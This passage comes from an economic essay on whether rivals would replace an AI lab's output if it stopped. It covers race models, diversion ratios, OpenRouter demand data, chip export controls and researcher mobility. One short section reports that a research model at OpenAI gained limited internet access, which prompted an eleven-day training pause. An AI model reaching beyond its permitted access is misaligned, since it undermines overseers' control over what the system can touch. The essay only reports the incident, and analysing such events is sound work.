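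Counting danger separately for each lab has the opposite effect on the result. If the danger came only from the most capable model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one lab stopping would reduce it only by slowing its rivals. At the speed Gan's rivals choose, the probability would be about 71 per cent instead of 57. Rivals might choose a different speed under that assumption, so the comparison shows only roughly how much the assumption matters.

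The labs in Gan's model also choose their speed once and never react to what they see, so the model cannot represent a pause that ends if nobody follows.

### Moving resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume from the start that each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, while safety lowers the chance that the result is catastrophic.

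Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it into speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. This suggests that if a lab closed and its rivals absorbed all its chips and staff, the remaining firms might spend more of their resources on safety because they would have fewer competitors. The risk would then fall even though the lab's inputs had been completely replaced. But this result comes from comparing industries with more and fewer firms, and doesn't cover the case where the firm that leaves is unusually careful.

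In a model by three economists, firms keep racing once there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This resembles the claim that others will build it anyway, but it describes what each firm finds profitable if it assumes the others will keep racing. If many firms stopped at once, the risk would change.

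UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. The replacement rate would then be negative, as in Gan's main case. But a similar result supports the argument that a careful lab's example makes its rivals safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that favours safety over speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris says such a project could encourage private firms to be more cautious. A private lab could claim the same benefit only if it actually moved more slowly than its rivals.

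*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that fear of the other side getting there first dominates both sides' decisions. A catastrophe would hurt both sides no matter which one caused it, so the harm cancels out when each compares moving now with waiting. This holds only if the danger is the same whichever side gets there first, which amounts to assuming that one side's restraint would not reduce the risk. A defender of the replacement claim needs to prove that assumption.

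### What happens after the rival catches up

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time, and they face no danger while the more capable one stays at or below the rising safety threshold. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace, the other firm races until it catches up, and the outcome then depends on what both firms do next.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. Racing throughout is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured in units of its initial profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.340, because the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety. If both firms instead keep to the threshold after the rival catches up, the leader's value is about 0.370 by the same formulas. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's value by about 1.5 per cent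 if the rival is determined to race and raises it by about 7 per cent if the rival is willing to stop.

Whether firms race or hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold does better by racing forever, whatever the rival does, so permanent restraint is impossible. If the danger is high, a leader gains by pausing briefly, even against a rival that always races. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The same lab with the same technology could then face a replacement rate near 1 or near 0, and we could not tell which by studying chips and customers.

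Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can see each other's models only after release. A firm could then race in secret until release and build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, joint restraint breaks down once the delay before rivals can see a model passes a certain length. Outside inspection of unreleased models would shorten this delay, so it might lower the replacement rate.

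### A rival that is behind and learns from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same description of AI progress to two countries, and in its model a pause by the leader achieves much more. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the learning closes about 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month.

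If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer. Suppose four-fifths of its speed comes from learning and a fifth from its own research. Treating its own research speed as constant, the time it needs to catch a stopped leader, as a multiple of the original lead, is:

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio of the follower's learning from the leader to its own research is u. When u = 4, catching up takes about twice as long as the follower's lag, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months. Gan took both durations from the AI Futures Project. They imply that learning supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. A follower that kept up entirely through its own research would need only six months to catch up.

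In Gan's simulation, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research instead, the probability falls to 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent if both pause. The pause delays the leader's finish by only about five months, from month 18 to about month 23, because its chips keep accumulating.

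Other forms of restraint do much worse. Gan splits the probability of catastrophe by which country causes it. Dividing the follower's increase by the leader's reduction gives a rough replacement rate for each policy, though Gan does not calculate these rates.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total | Implied replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
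| Races | 67% | 13% | 80% | |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Spends a steady 2.5% of computing power on research | 24% | 33% | 57% | 0.5 |
| Spends a steady 0.85% | 13% | 59% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 1.9 |

With a ceiling on monthly risk, the follower adds almost twice as much danger as the leader avoids. A ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable, which gives the follower time to match its capabilities with less safety knowledge. A pause at the start, by contrast, holds the leader back while the follower's models are still relatively weak. The rates somewhat overstate the follower's reaction, because when the leader causes fewer catastrophes, the follower has more time to cause one even if its behavior doesn't change.

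These results assume that the danger ends once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can then prevent disasters elsewhere. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the 12-month pause lowers the total only from 99 to 94 per cent, and the slowest steady pace does best of the five, at 72 per cent. So the ranking of policies depends on an assumption that nobody can check in advance.

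The 12-month pause also depends on the leader having a large lead. If a lab is one month ahead and its rivals learn from it to the same extent, it could pause for only about two months before they overtook it. A pause by both countries could last longer because neither would gain on the other. After 24 months the risk would be about 7 per cent, as long as the danger ends when the first one finishes. But both sides would keep accumulating chips, so each would have less and less time to respond if the other cheated. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up in 12 months at the start of the agreement and in under six months two years later.

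### Do developers catch up where they lag?

The race models disagree about whether rivals depend on the leader for their progress, and data on released AI models offer a little evidence on this. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of their comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for skills such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

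For each new release, Raman and colleagues compared how much the developer improved in a skill with how far the developer had trailed the best rival beforehand. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but their checks suggest that measurement error alone doesn't explain it.

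The field has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in LM Arena scores between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4 times. This supports the claim that rivals could soon match a lab that stopped, at least in the kinds of conversation that LM Arena tests.

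If the leader's progress had caused its rivals to improve, the same relationship would suggest less replacement. A rival would improve by almost 10 points less at its next release if the leader were 20 points weaker. But Raman and colleagues found that developers caught up mainly in skills where they were weak, not in those where a rival was unusually strong. This suggests that they were making the easiest improvements, which they might have done without the leader. The researchers caution that they cannot tell from their data what caused the convergence, because competition and model development change together.

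The catch-up was strongest among weaker models, so it may apply less well to the few labs that could replace a leader. Some differences between developers also lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the developer was better in every quarter, or worse in every quarter, than its overall rating would suggest. A rival with a similar overall rating might therefore be worse at what a lab's customers need. The ratings also exclude unreleased models, which could replace a lab's lost output most quickly.

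## Could the replacement rate for AI services be measured?

Leaderboard ratings show how good a rival's models are, but not how many of a lab's customers would switch to them. Economists measure this switching with the diversion ratio, the share of a product's lost buyers who go to a particular rival. The sum of the ratios for all rivals is the replacement rate for the lab's services.

The ratio works for products that differ from one another because it can be calculated from customer counts before and after a product is withdrawn, without a common price. It also allows for one lab being a much closer substitute than another.

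If lab A withdraws, its diversion ratio to lab B is:

(B's share after A withdraws − B's share before) / A's share before

*Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) measures second choices directly by having people choose a book and then choose again with that book removed. A lab's customers could answer the same kind of question, much as managers told Martin and colleagues whether a carbon price would make them move production abroad.

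Without data on second choices, economists often use the logit model. In its simplest form, customers who lose a product switch to the remaining options in proportion to their existing popularity. The fraction who switch to a given rival is then that rival's share divided by one minus the withdrawn product's share. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) applies this formula to firms' revenues.

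Suppose lab A has 40 per cent of the potential market, lab B has 24 and lab C has 16. The other 20 per cent is the outside option, meaning potential customers who buy from none of the three. If A withdraws, B gets 24/60 of its customers (40 per cent) and C gets 16/60 (27 per cent). The remaining third go without, so the replacement rate is 67 per cent.

The replacement rate depends heavily on how many people could use AI but don't, and nobody counts them. If the outside option were 50 per cent of the market and the labs' sales stood in the same proportions, the replacement rate would be 33 per cent. Researchers face the same problem in other markets. Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang (2026), in *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares*, cite a survey of 29 articles in leading economics journals that used a more flexible version of the logit model. In 24 of them the researchers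 assumed the size of the market, and only five checked whether the assumption mattered.

The simple model also rules out a negative replacement rate, because in it rivals can only gain when a product leaves. In *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026), the standard model estimated that 94 per cent of the demand a product lost after a price rise went to the outside option. A model that allows for buyers' limited attention put the figure at 139 per cent, which means that the other products lost buyers too. Something similar could happen if the exit of a well-known lab made companies less interested in AI as a whole.

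### What customers do when prices change

Most public evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its users are mostly young companies, and about half of recent use is for programming.

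Several companies on OpenRouter may host the same open model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and charge different prices for it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared these hosts on the same days. When a host raised its price by 1 per cent, customers bought about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens from it.

This elasticity of −1.11 is the wrong input for the oil formula because it counts a customer's move from one host to another as lost demand, even though the customer still uses the same model. Demirer and colleagues point out that total AI use must therefore respond less strongly to price. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response is not a customer's decision. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, and the abstract of the version that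 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 no longer mentions them.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that demand is inelastic overall and that companies keep paying for expensive models for important tasks. This suggests a high replacement rate, because customers who lost access to one lab's models would pay a rival more rather than go without. But this is a short-run result, and Demirer and colleagues think demand may respond much more to price over several years, because firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

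Data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, show how larger companies use AI models. In any given month, more than half of the firms used a single model. The share using several rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their use. A firm that has barely tried a second model would probably need time to test one and adapt its software, so replacement could be slow in the first weeks after a withdrawal. The data are less useful for studying switching between labs, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's.

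Some developers have already recorded their second choice of model on OpenRouter, which lets them name a fallback that takes over under conditions they set. A tally of these settings, weighted by use, would give diversion ratios without a demand model, and each outage would test whether customers were content with the fallback. However, the tally would show only which substitutes people accept temporarily, and their permanent choices may differ.

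### What happens when a new model arrives

A model's launch can suggest what would happen if it were withdrawn. Users it took from rivals would probably go back to them, but most of the use that did not exist before the launch might disappear.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found both patterns on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped immediately, while use of the rival models he tracked showed no obvious change. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, earlier that month. It soon became the most used model in the comparison, and use of the others did not fall. Demirer and colleagues later confirmed both results and estimated that use shifted from the old Claude to the new one nearly one for one.

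Neither pattern gives the replacement rate for a whole lab. The Claude launch shows that Anthropic's customers saw one Claude model as the best substitute for another, but if Anthropic exited, both models would be gone, and the launch doesn't show where customers would go next. The Gemini result may overstate how much use was new, because some developers could have moved to OpenRouter from Google's own service and would look like new demand in OpenRouter's data. Fradkin lists such moves among the main threats to the method, along with other events in the same weeks.

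Market growth can also make a loss of market share look like substitution. After xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, in August 2025, Google and Anthropic lost a large part of their market share. Yet Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate substitution away from other models. If a market grows from 100 units to 125 and a newcomer supplies all the growth, the share of an incumbent that still sells 50 units falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

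### Open and closed models

Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, accounted for about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in Nagle and Yue's data, although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Many customers stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. Nagle and Yue could not tell whether the reason was the effort of switching, trust in a brand, or reluctance to use foreign models.

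Which service would replace a withdrawn one depends on why customers pay extra for closed models. Those who pay because they trust the big closed labs would move to another of those labs. If customers stay because switching is a nuisance, a withdrawal would force them to switch anyway, and they might then be as willing to choose a cheap open model as any other.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, estimated how strongly the two groups compete. It used a nested logit model, which allows for customers preferring to stay within a group. A 1 per cent price rise for one product increased the use of others in the same group by about 0.13 per cent, and of those in the other group by less than 0.01 per cent. The first effect was about 15 times the second, with a margin of error from 10 to 49.

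The effect on the replacement rate can be large. In the table, which uses three imaginary labs, A and B are closed, C is open, and A withdraws. The nested rows use Lisk's estimate of how strongly customers stay within a group, but the results for these labs are an illustration and don't come from the paper.

| Model | Outside option | Go to B | Go to C | Go without | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
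| Simple logit | 20% | 40% | 27% | 33% | 67% |
| Simple logit | 50% | 20% | 13% | 67% | 33% |
| Nested logit | 20% | 87% | 6% | 7% | 93% |
| Nested logit | 50% | 80% | 3% | 17% | 83% |

The same sales figures are therefore compatible with rates from 33 to 93 per cent. Lisk assumed an outside option of 50 per cent, and found that a smaller one substantially changed the estimated response to a product's own price (from −0.78 to −1.10) but hardly changed the ratio between the groups. In these data the outside option also includes everyone who buys directly from a lab, so a customer who leaves OpenRouter for a rival's own website counts as going without. This would make a measured replacement rate too low.

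Estimates of this kind also go out of date quickly. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 45 per cent in August 2025 and 25 per cent in December. By 2026 it had reached 69 per cent, according to the investor Tunguz. Customers may rarely switch between open and closed models over a small price difference, but a good new model may still lead many to switch or attract many new customers.

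### A large discount

In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, Terra and Luna, and OpenRouter published the results in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. OpenRouter customers paid half price from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenAI also lowered its list prices from 30 July. Together, the two reductions made Luna 90 per cent cheaper and Terra 60 per cent cheaper. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, and their combined share of all tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent.

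Competitors lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the share gained by Terra and Luna came from other companies. But most competitors' token counts rose during the discount, so part of their lost share reflects extra use of Terra and Luna rather than customers switching. The published figures cannot separate the two, so the three-quarters figure is not a reliable diversion ratio.

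The figures are more useful for testing the simple logit model, which predicts that Terra and Luna would draw from every other model in proportion to its share. Competitors held 92.9 per cent of the market beforehand and OpenAI's other models held 6.4 per cent, so about 94 per cent of the gain should have come from competitors. Instead, OpenAI's other models lost nearly 30 per cent of their share, while competitors lost about 6 per cent of theirs. Customers apparently moved within one company's range far more readily than between companies, as they did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived. Some of that movement would have happened without a discount, because Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old and were already replacing older OpenAI models.

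About 32 per cent of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount kept using them in the following six days, and 18 per cent used them at least as heavily as before. The lower list prices stayed in force, so these customers did not go back to paying the original price. Still, some customers who try a rival do not come back, and a lab that withdrew a service for a few weeks might lose some business for much longer.

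OpenAI then halved the price of Sol, its flagship, on OpenRouter and one other platform but not on its own service. Yang Chen (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis was suspicious of the move, noting that the two platforms carry a tiny part of OpenAI's business but are the main public source of data investors use to estimate market shares. Whatever OpenAI intended, a company can change these figures at little cost, which is a good reason not to base a replacement rate on them alone. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

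### When customers lose a model

A price cut shows how customers at the margin respond. A withdrawal also affects the customers who valued the product most and would never have left over price. Sometimes an event takes a model away from only some people, which gives researchers a natural experiment.

Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) used a national ban from those months to study software developers. No other general-purpose chatbot was publicly available in the countries studied, so almost nobody could switch to a rival. The researchers still had to check whether developers used a specialised coding assistant or got round the ban with a VPN. A ban under those conditions measures the value of having any chatbot. The same ban in 2026, with many rivals available, would measure something closer to a diversion ratio.

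Labs also retire their own models on dates they announce in advance. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026 with 60 to 114 days' notice, Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI scheduled six models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Requests to a retired model fail, so its customers must choose again, and public code would show what some of them chose. Most will stay with the same lab, which normally offers a successor. The useful number is the share who switch to another company, which is probably a low estimate of the share willing to switch.

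### Restrictions on who may buy

Anthropic did not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere with majority owners in unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, lost access while a locally owned one kept it. A researcher with records of both companies' AI spending could compare them to estimate how much of the Chinese-owned company's spending on Anthropic's models moved to other American labs, how much moved to Chinese labs and how much disappeared.

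Public data are too coarse to measure the replacement rate. If many of the affected companies had switched to Chinese open models on OpenRouter, those models' share should have risen in the following months, but it fell, partly because of xAI's popular new model. The companies may never have used OpenRouter. Some may also have kept using Claude through a reseller, which would look like a loss in Anthropic's direct sales with no gain for another provider. Chinese owners might have preferred Chinese suppliers anyway, for political reasons that would not affect a European customer.

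Anthropic lost a single large customer in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department almost immediately after the order. Federal contract records could show how much of the money once meant for Claude went to each rival and how long each agency took to switch.

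The speed of OpenAI's agreement is limited evidence for the replacement claim, because agencies still had to move their software and retrain staff. Some of the most important uses are also classified. Agencies were acting under orders, so their choices are weak evidence of which model they thought was the next best. Anthropic went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the order in March, which gave agencies a reason to delay switching. A researcher could mistake delays caused by this legal uncertainty for a lack of good substitutes.

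### A model that few could use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave access to a group of large American firms and organisations, and in June to about 150 more. For everyone else the forgone output was a general release, and the replacement rate depends on how well other models substituted for it.

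Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted the flaws that firms disclosed in their own products. Firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, an increase of about 36 a month per firm. Chinese firms could use Chinese models during these months but showed no comparable rise. For this task and over this period, the available alternatives replaced little of what Mythos could do.

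The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic picked firms that write some of the world's most widely used software, and these firms may have had more flaws to find. Disclosure rules in China differ, although Mosk found no sign that they tightened around the launch. Mythos also affected firms that didn't have it. Independent researchers who had been searching the code of firms with Mythos found fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' products, where they reported about two and a half times as many as before. Disclosures in the comparison group could therefore rise even if no rival model improved, which would make alternatives look better than they were.

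How long rivals took to catch up depends on the test. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to build working attacks on flawed software, Mythos scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's own best public model. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models had taken over a harder simulated network than the one Mythos first beat, in every completed run. That puts the delay at eight months at most, and the models may have been ready much earlier. Customers' wait also differed from developers', because OpenAI limits the riskiest uses of its public models.

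The delay had some value. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds at the firms with access, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because many more flaws were found that attackers had not yet exploited.

### Eleven days without training

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Of the four events, only this one involved a lab holding back development instead of a product. Customers kept their service, so researchers cannot learn much from their behaviour and would have to look at whether rivals brought forward their releases, hired faster or rented more chips.

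OpenAI's eleven-day pause was too short to measure the replacement rate. Companies plan training months ahead, so a model that a competitor released in October was almost certainly well under way before the pause. Release dates also slip by weeks for ordinary reasons, which would hide a response of a few days. OpenAI may have made up the lost time by running more experiments afterwards, leaving no lost output for others to replace. Rivals could react only after they heard about the pause and judged how long it would last. Since they could expect it to be brief, they had little reason to change course in either direction, so their behavior is poor evidence of what they would do if OpenAI stopped for good.

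### Replacing a service and replacing progress

With better records, researchers could probably estimate how many of a lab's customers would be served by rivals if the lab stopped serving them. That estimate would mostly reflect ordinary work. In December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a common index of ability, while the best available model scored above 0.7. The models used for translation averaged 0.32, and those used for programming averaged 0.51. Most customers could have switched suppliers without needing the best model.

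Rivals could therefore take over most of a lab's service within weeks but replace none of its frontier capability until they had built an equivalent model. A company that quotes a high replacement rate for services has not shown that others would build the same AI anyway.

To measure how rivals replace a lab's frontier capability, researchers need to estimate when those rivals would have reached the same capability if the lab had carried on. Catch-up on leaderboards does not provide this estimate, because the leader was present throughout. Researchers could collect forecasts of each rival's next models before a withdrawal and compare them with what the rivals then release. A leading lab's permanent exit would give the clearest result, but none has been observed, and researchers could not separate the effect of a single exit from other changes that year.

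The two kinds of replacement also affect each other. Customers who move to a rival use chips that it could otherwise use for its next model, as Gan points out, but they also bring revenue that can pay for more chips. A high diversion ratio could therefore speed up or slow down progress at the remaining labs, depending on how quickly they can turn the extra revenue into computing capacity and researchers.

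## Could it be measured for computing capacity, talent and capital?

Rivals can replace a lab's progress only if they have enough chips, researchers and money. A lab that stops may free some of these resources, and the share that others use depends on whether the total supply is fixed.

A lab buys these inputs, whereas an oil company sells its oil, so the leakage formula works in reverse. When a lab stops buying chips, the price falls, other buyers take more and manufacturers make fewer. The share of the lab's chips that goes to other buyers is:

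share taken up = −demand elasticity / (supply elasticity − demand elasticity)

Suppose manufacturers sell a million chips a year at $30,000 each, and a lab stops buying 100,000 of them. With a demand elasticity of −1, each 1 per cent fall in the price leads other buyers to want about 10,000 more chips. If the number of chips is fixed, the supply elasticity is 0 and the formula gives 1. The price falls by 10 per cent, to $27,000, and other buyers take all 100,000 chips. If the supply elasticity is 1, the price falls by 5 per cent, other buyers take 50,000 chips, and manufacturers make 50,000 fewer. If it is 3, other buyers take 25,000.

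Fixed supply therefore has opposite effects for oil and for chips. Nobody replaces a withdrawn barrel if no other producer can pump more, but other buyers take every chip a lab gives up if manufacturers make the same number at any price.

This applies only to inputs that the lab gives up. A lab that stops training but keeps its chips to serve customers and its staff to do safety research frees up nothing for rivals.

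### Chips and data centres

The supply of advanced chips was close to fixed in 2026. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank report on whether sales to China leave American buyers short, describes "near-total supply inelasticity". Customers wanted about three times as many of the most advanced wafers as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce, and some reportedly offered double the usual price. The three main makers of the specialised memory in AI chips had sold their whole output for the year, and two do not expect mass production at their new factories before 2027.

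In early 2026, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reportedly moved production capacity from its older H200 chips to its newest ones, for which American customers were waiting. It had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers and had stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports.

The replacement rate can depend on the unit used. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, because both chips use the same memory. If Chinese buyers gave up those H200s, the replacement rate would be 75 per cent by number of chips but about 170 per cent by processing power.

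Not every chip is scarce. In late 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 unsold H200s, and IFP found only weak public evidence that American customers would have bought them at the price China was paying. Yet the cost of renting an H200 already installed in a data centre rose by about a quarter during the year. Customers may have been short of power and cooling, which an installed chip already has.

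*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 in Germany. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Rivals are therefore likely to pay well for a departing lab's finished data centres. Its planned ones may not all be built, because over several years developers can respond to weaker demand by building fewer.

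Labs already lease capacity from one another. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). By October the two companies had agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that such leases now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects.

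These leases show that a rival will quickly take capacity that another lab cannot use well. They are weaker evidence of how much output the leasing lab gives up. When SpaceX first disclosed the deal, it told investors that it had enough capacity left for its own models, as quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. If so, the first lease did not reduce xAI's own output.

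Long contracts would probably speed up a transfer of computing capacity to rivals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic stopped training models, it would still owe the rent, and rivals would be the most likely subtenants if its contracts allowed subletting.

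### Export controls on chips

The closest real case of a withdrawal of computing capacity is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. The buyers did not choose to stop, so the quantity to measure is how much of the lost capacity they could replace. This bears on the claim that Chinese developers would carry on if American labs stopped.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It puts legal imports by Chinese companies at about 460,000, smuggled chips at 452,000, domestic production at 904,000 and remote access to foreign data centres at about 1.03 million. The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to 2.8 million,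 though its author warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

To turn these figures into a replacement rate, we also need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that they owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk puts the world total at about 20 million H100s. The table covers three cases, in which Chinese companies would have legally bought 15, 20 or 30 per cent of that total without the controls. Subtracting the 460,000 they did buy gives the denied capacity in each case.

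| Legal purchases without controls | Denied capacity | Made up by smuggling | With Chinese-made chips added | With foreign data centres added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.54 million | 18% | 53% | 94% |
| 4 million | 3.54 million | 13% | 38% | 67% |
| 6 million | 5.54 million | 8% | 24% | 43% |

The last two columns are probably too high, because they count every Chinese-made or rented chip as a response to the controls, and some would have been made or rented anyway. The controls also cover chipmaking machines. Without those restrictions, China's main chipmaker could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). If so, the controls reduced China's domestic chip production, and that reduction should be counted as a loss.

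Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. One adds up the chips that allegedly went missing outside China and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the typical volume of each. The alleged cases come to about 280,000 H100s, and two companies account for almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI's central guess is that reporters and prosecutors detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but its range is 10 to 80 per cent.

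Other estimates give only limited confirmation because they share figures and methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, or about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

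A rule change in April 2025 might have allowed a direct measurement. The United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of chips into China over the next three months. Comparing the increase in smuggling with the loss of legal H20s would require a separate count for each quarter. Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't provide this because the model behind them already assumes that sellers could handle larger volumes during the ban.

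Higher costs are another hint that replacement was incomplete. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without controls. If smuggled, rented and domestic chips were perfect substitutes for the banned ones, and just as plentiful, the cost would not have risen.

### A cap on computation

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) already uses the term "AI leakage", but in a narrower sense. It proposes a limit on the power that companies may use to run AI models, with tradable allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect that companies would move abroad if they had to buy the allowances, which they call AI leakage. To prevent this, they recommend free allowances, as in the EU carbon market.

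Bornstein and Bedi don't estimate the size of this leakage, which comes from limits on use. Their mathematical model has a single company that faces fixed prices and cannot move. The company uses less computation under the cap, but the model has no rivals that could take over its work. They also exempt training from the cap to avoid harming research, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might move some from serving customers to training its next model, which would be leakage within the company.

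### What happens when researchers leave or arrive

The number of experienced AI researchers is also nearly fixed for a year or two, so if a lab closed, rivals would probably hire most of its research staff. Predicting what they would achieve elsewhere is harder, but economists have studied scientists who suddenly disappeared from a field or arrived in one.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the output of the scientists' co-authors before and after the death with that of co-authors of similar stars who lived. After the death, the co-authors' quality-weighted publications fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Working on similar ideas mattered more than working nearby, which suggests that losing the star's ideas reduced the co-authors' output more than losing everyday contact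 did.

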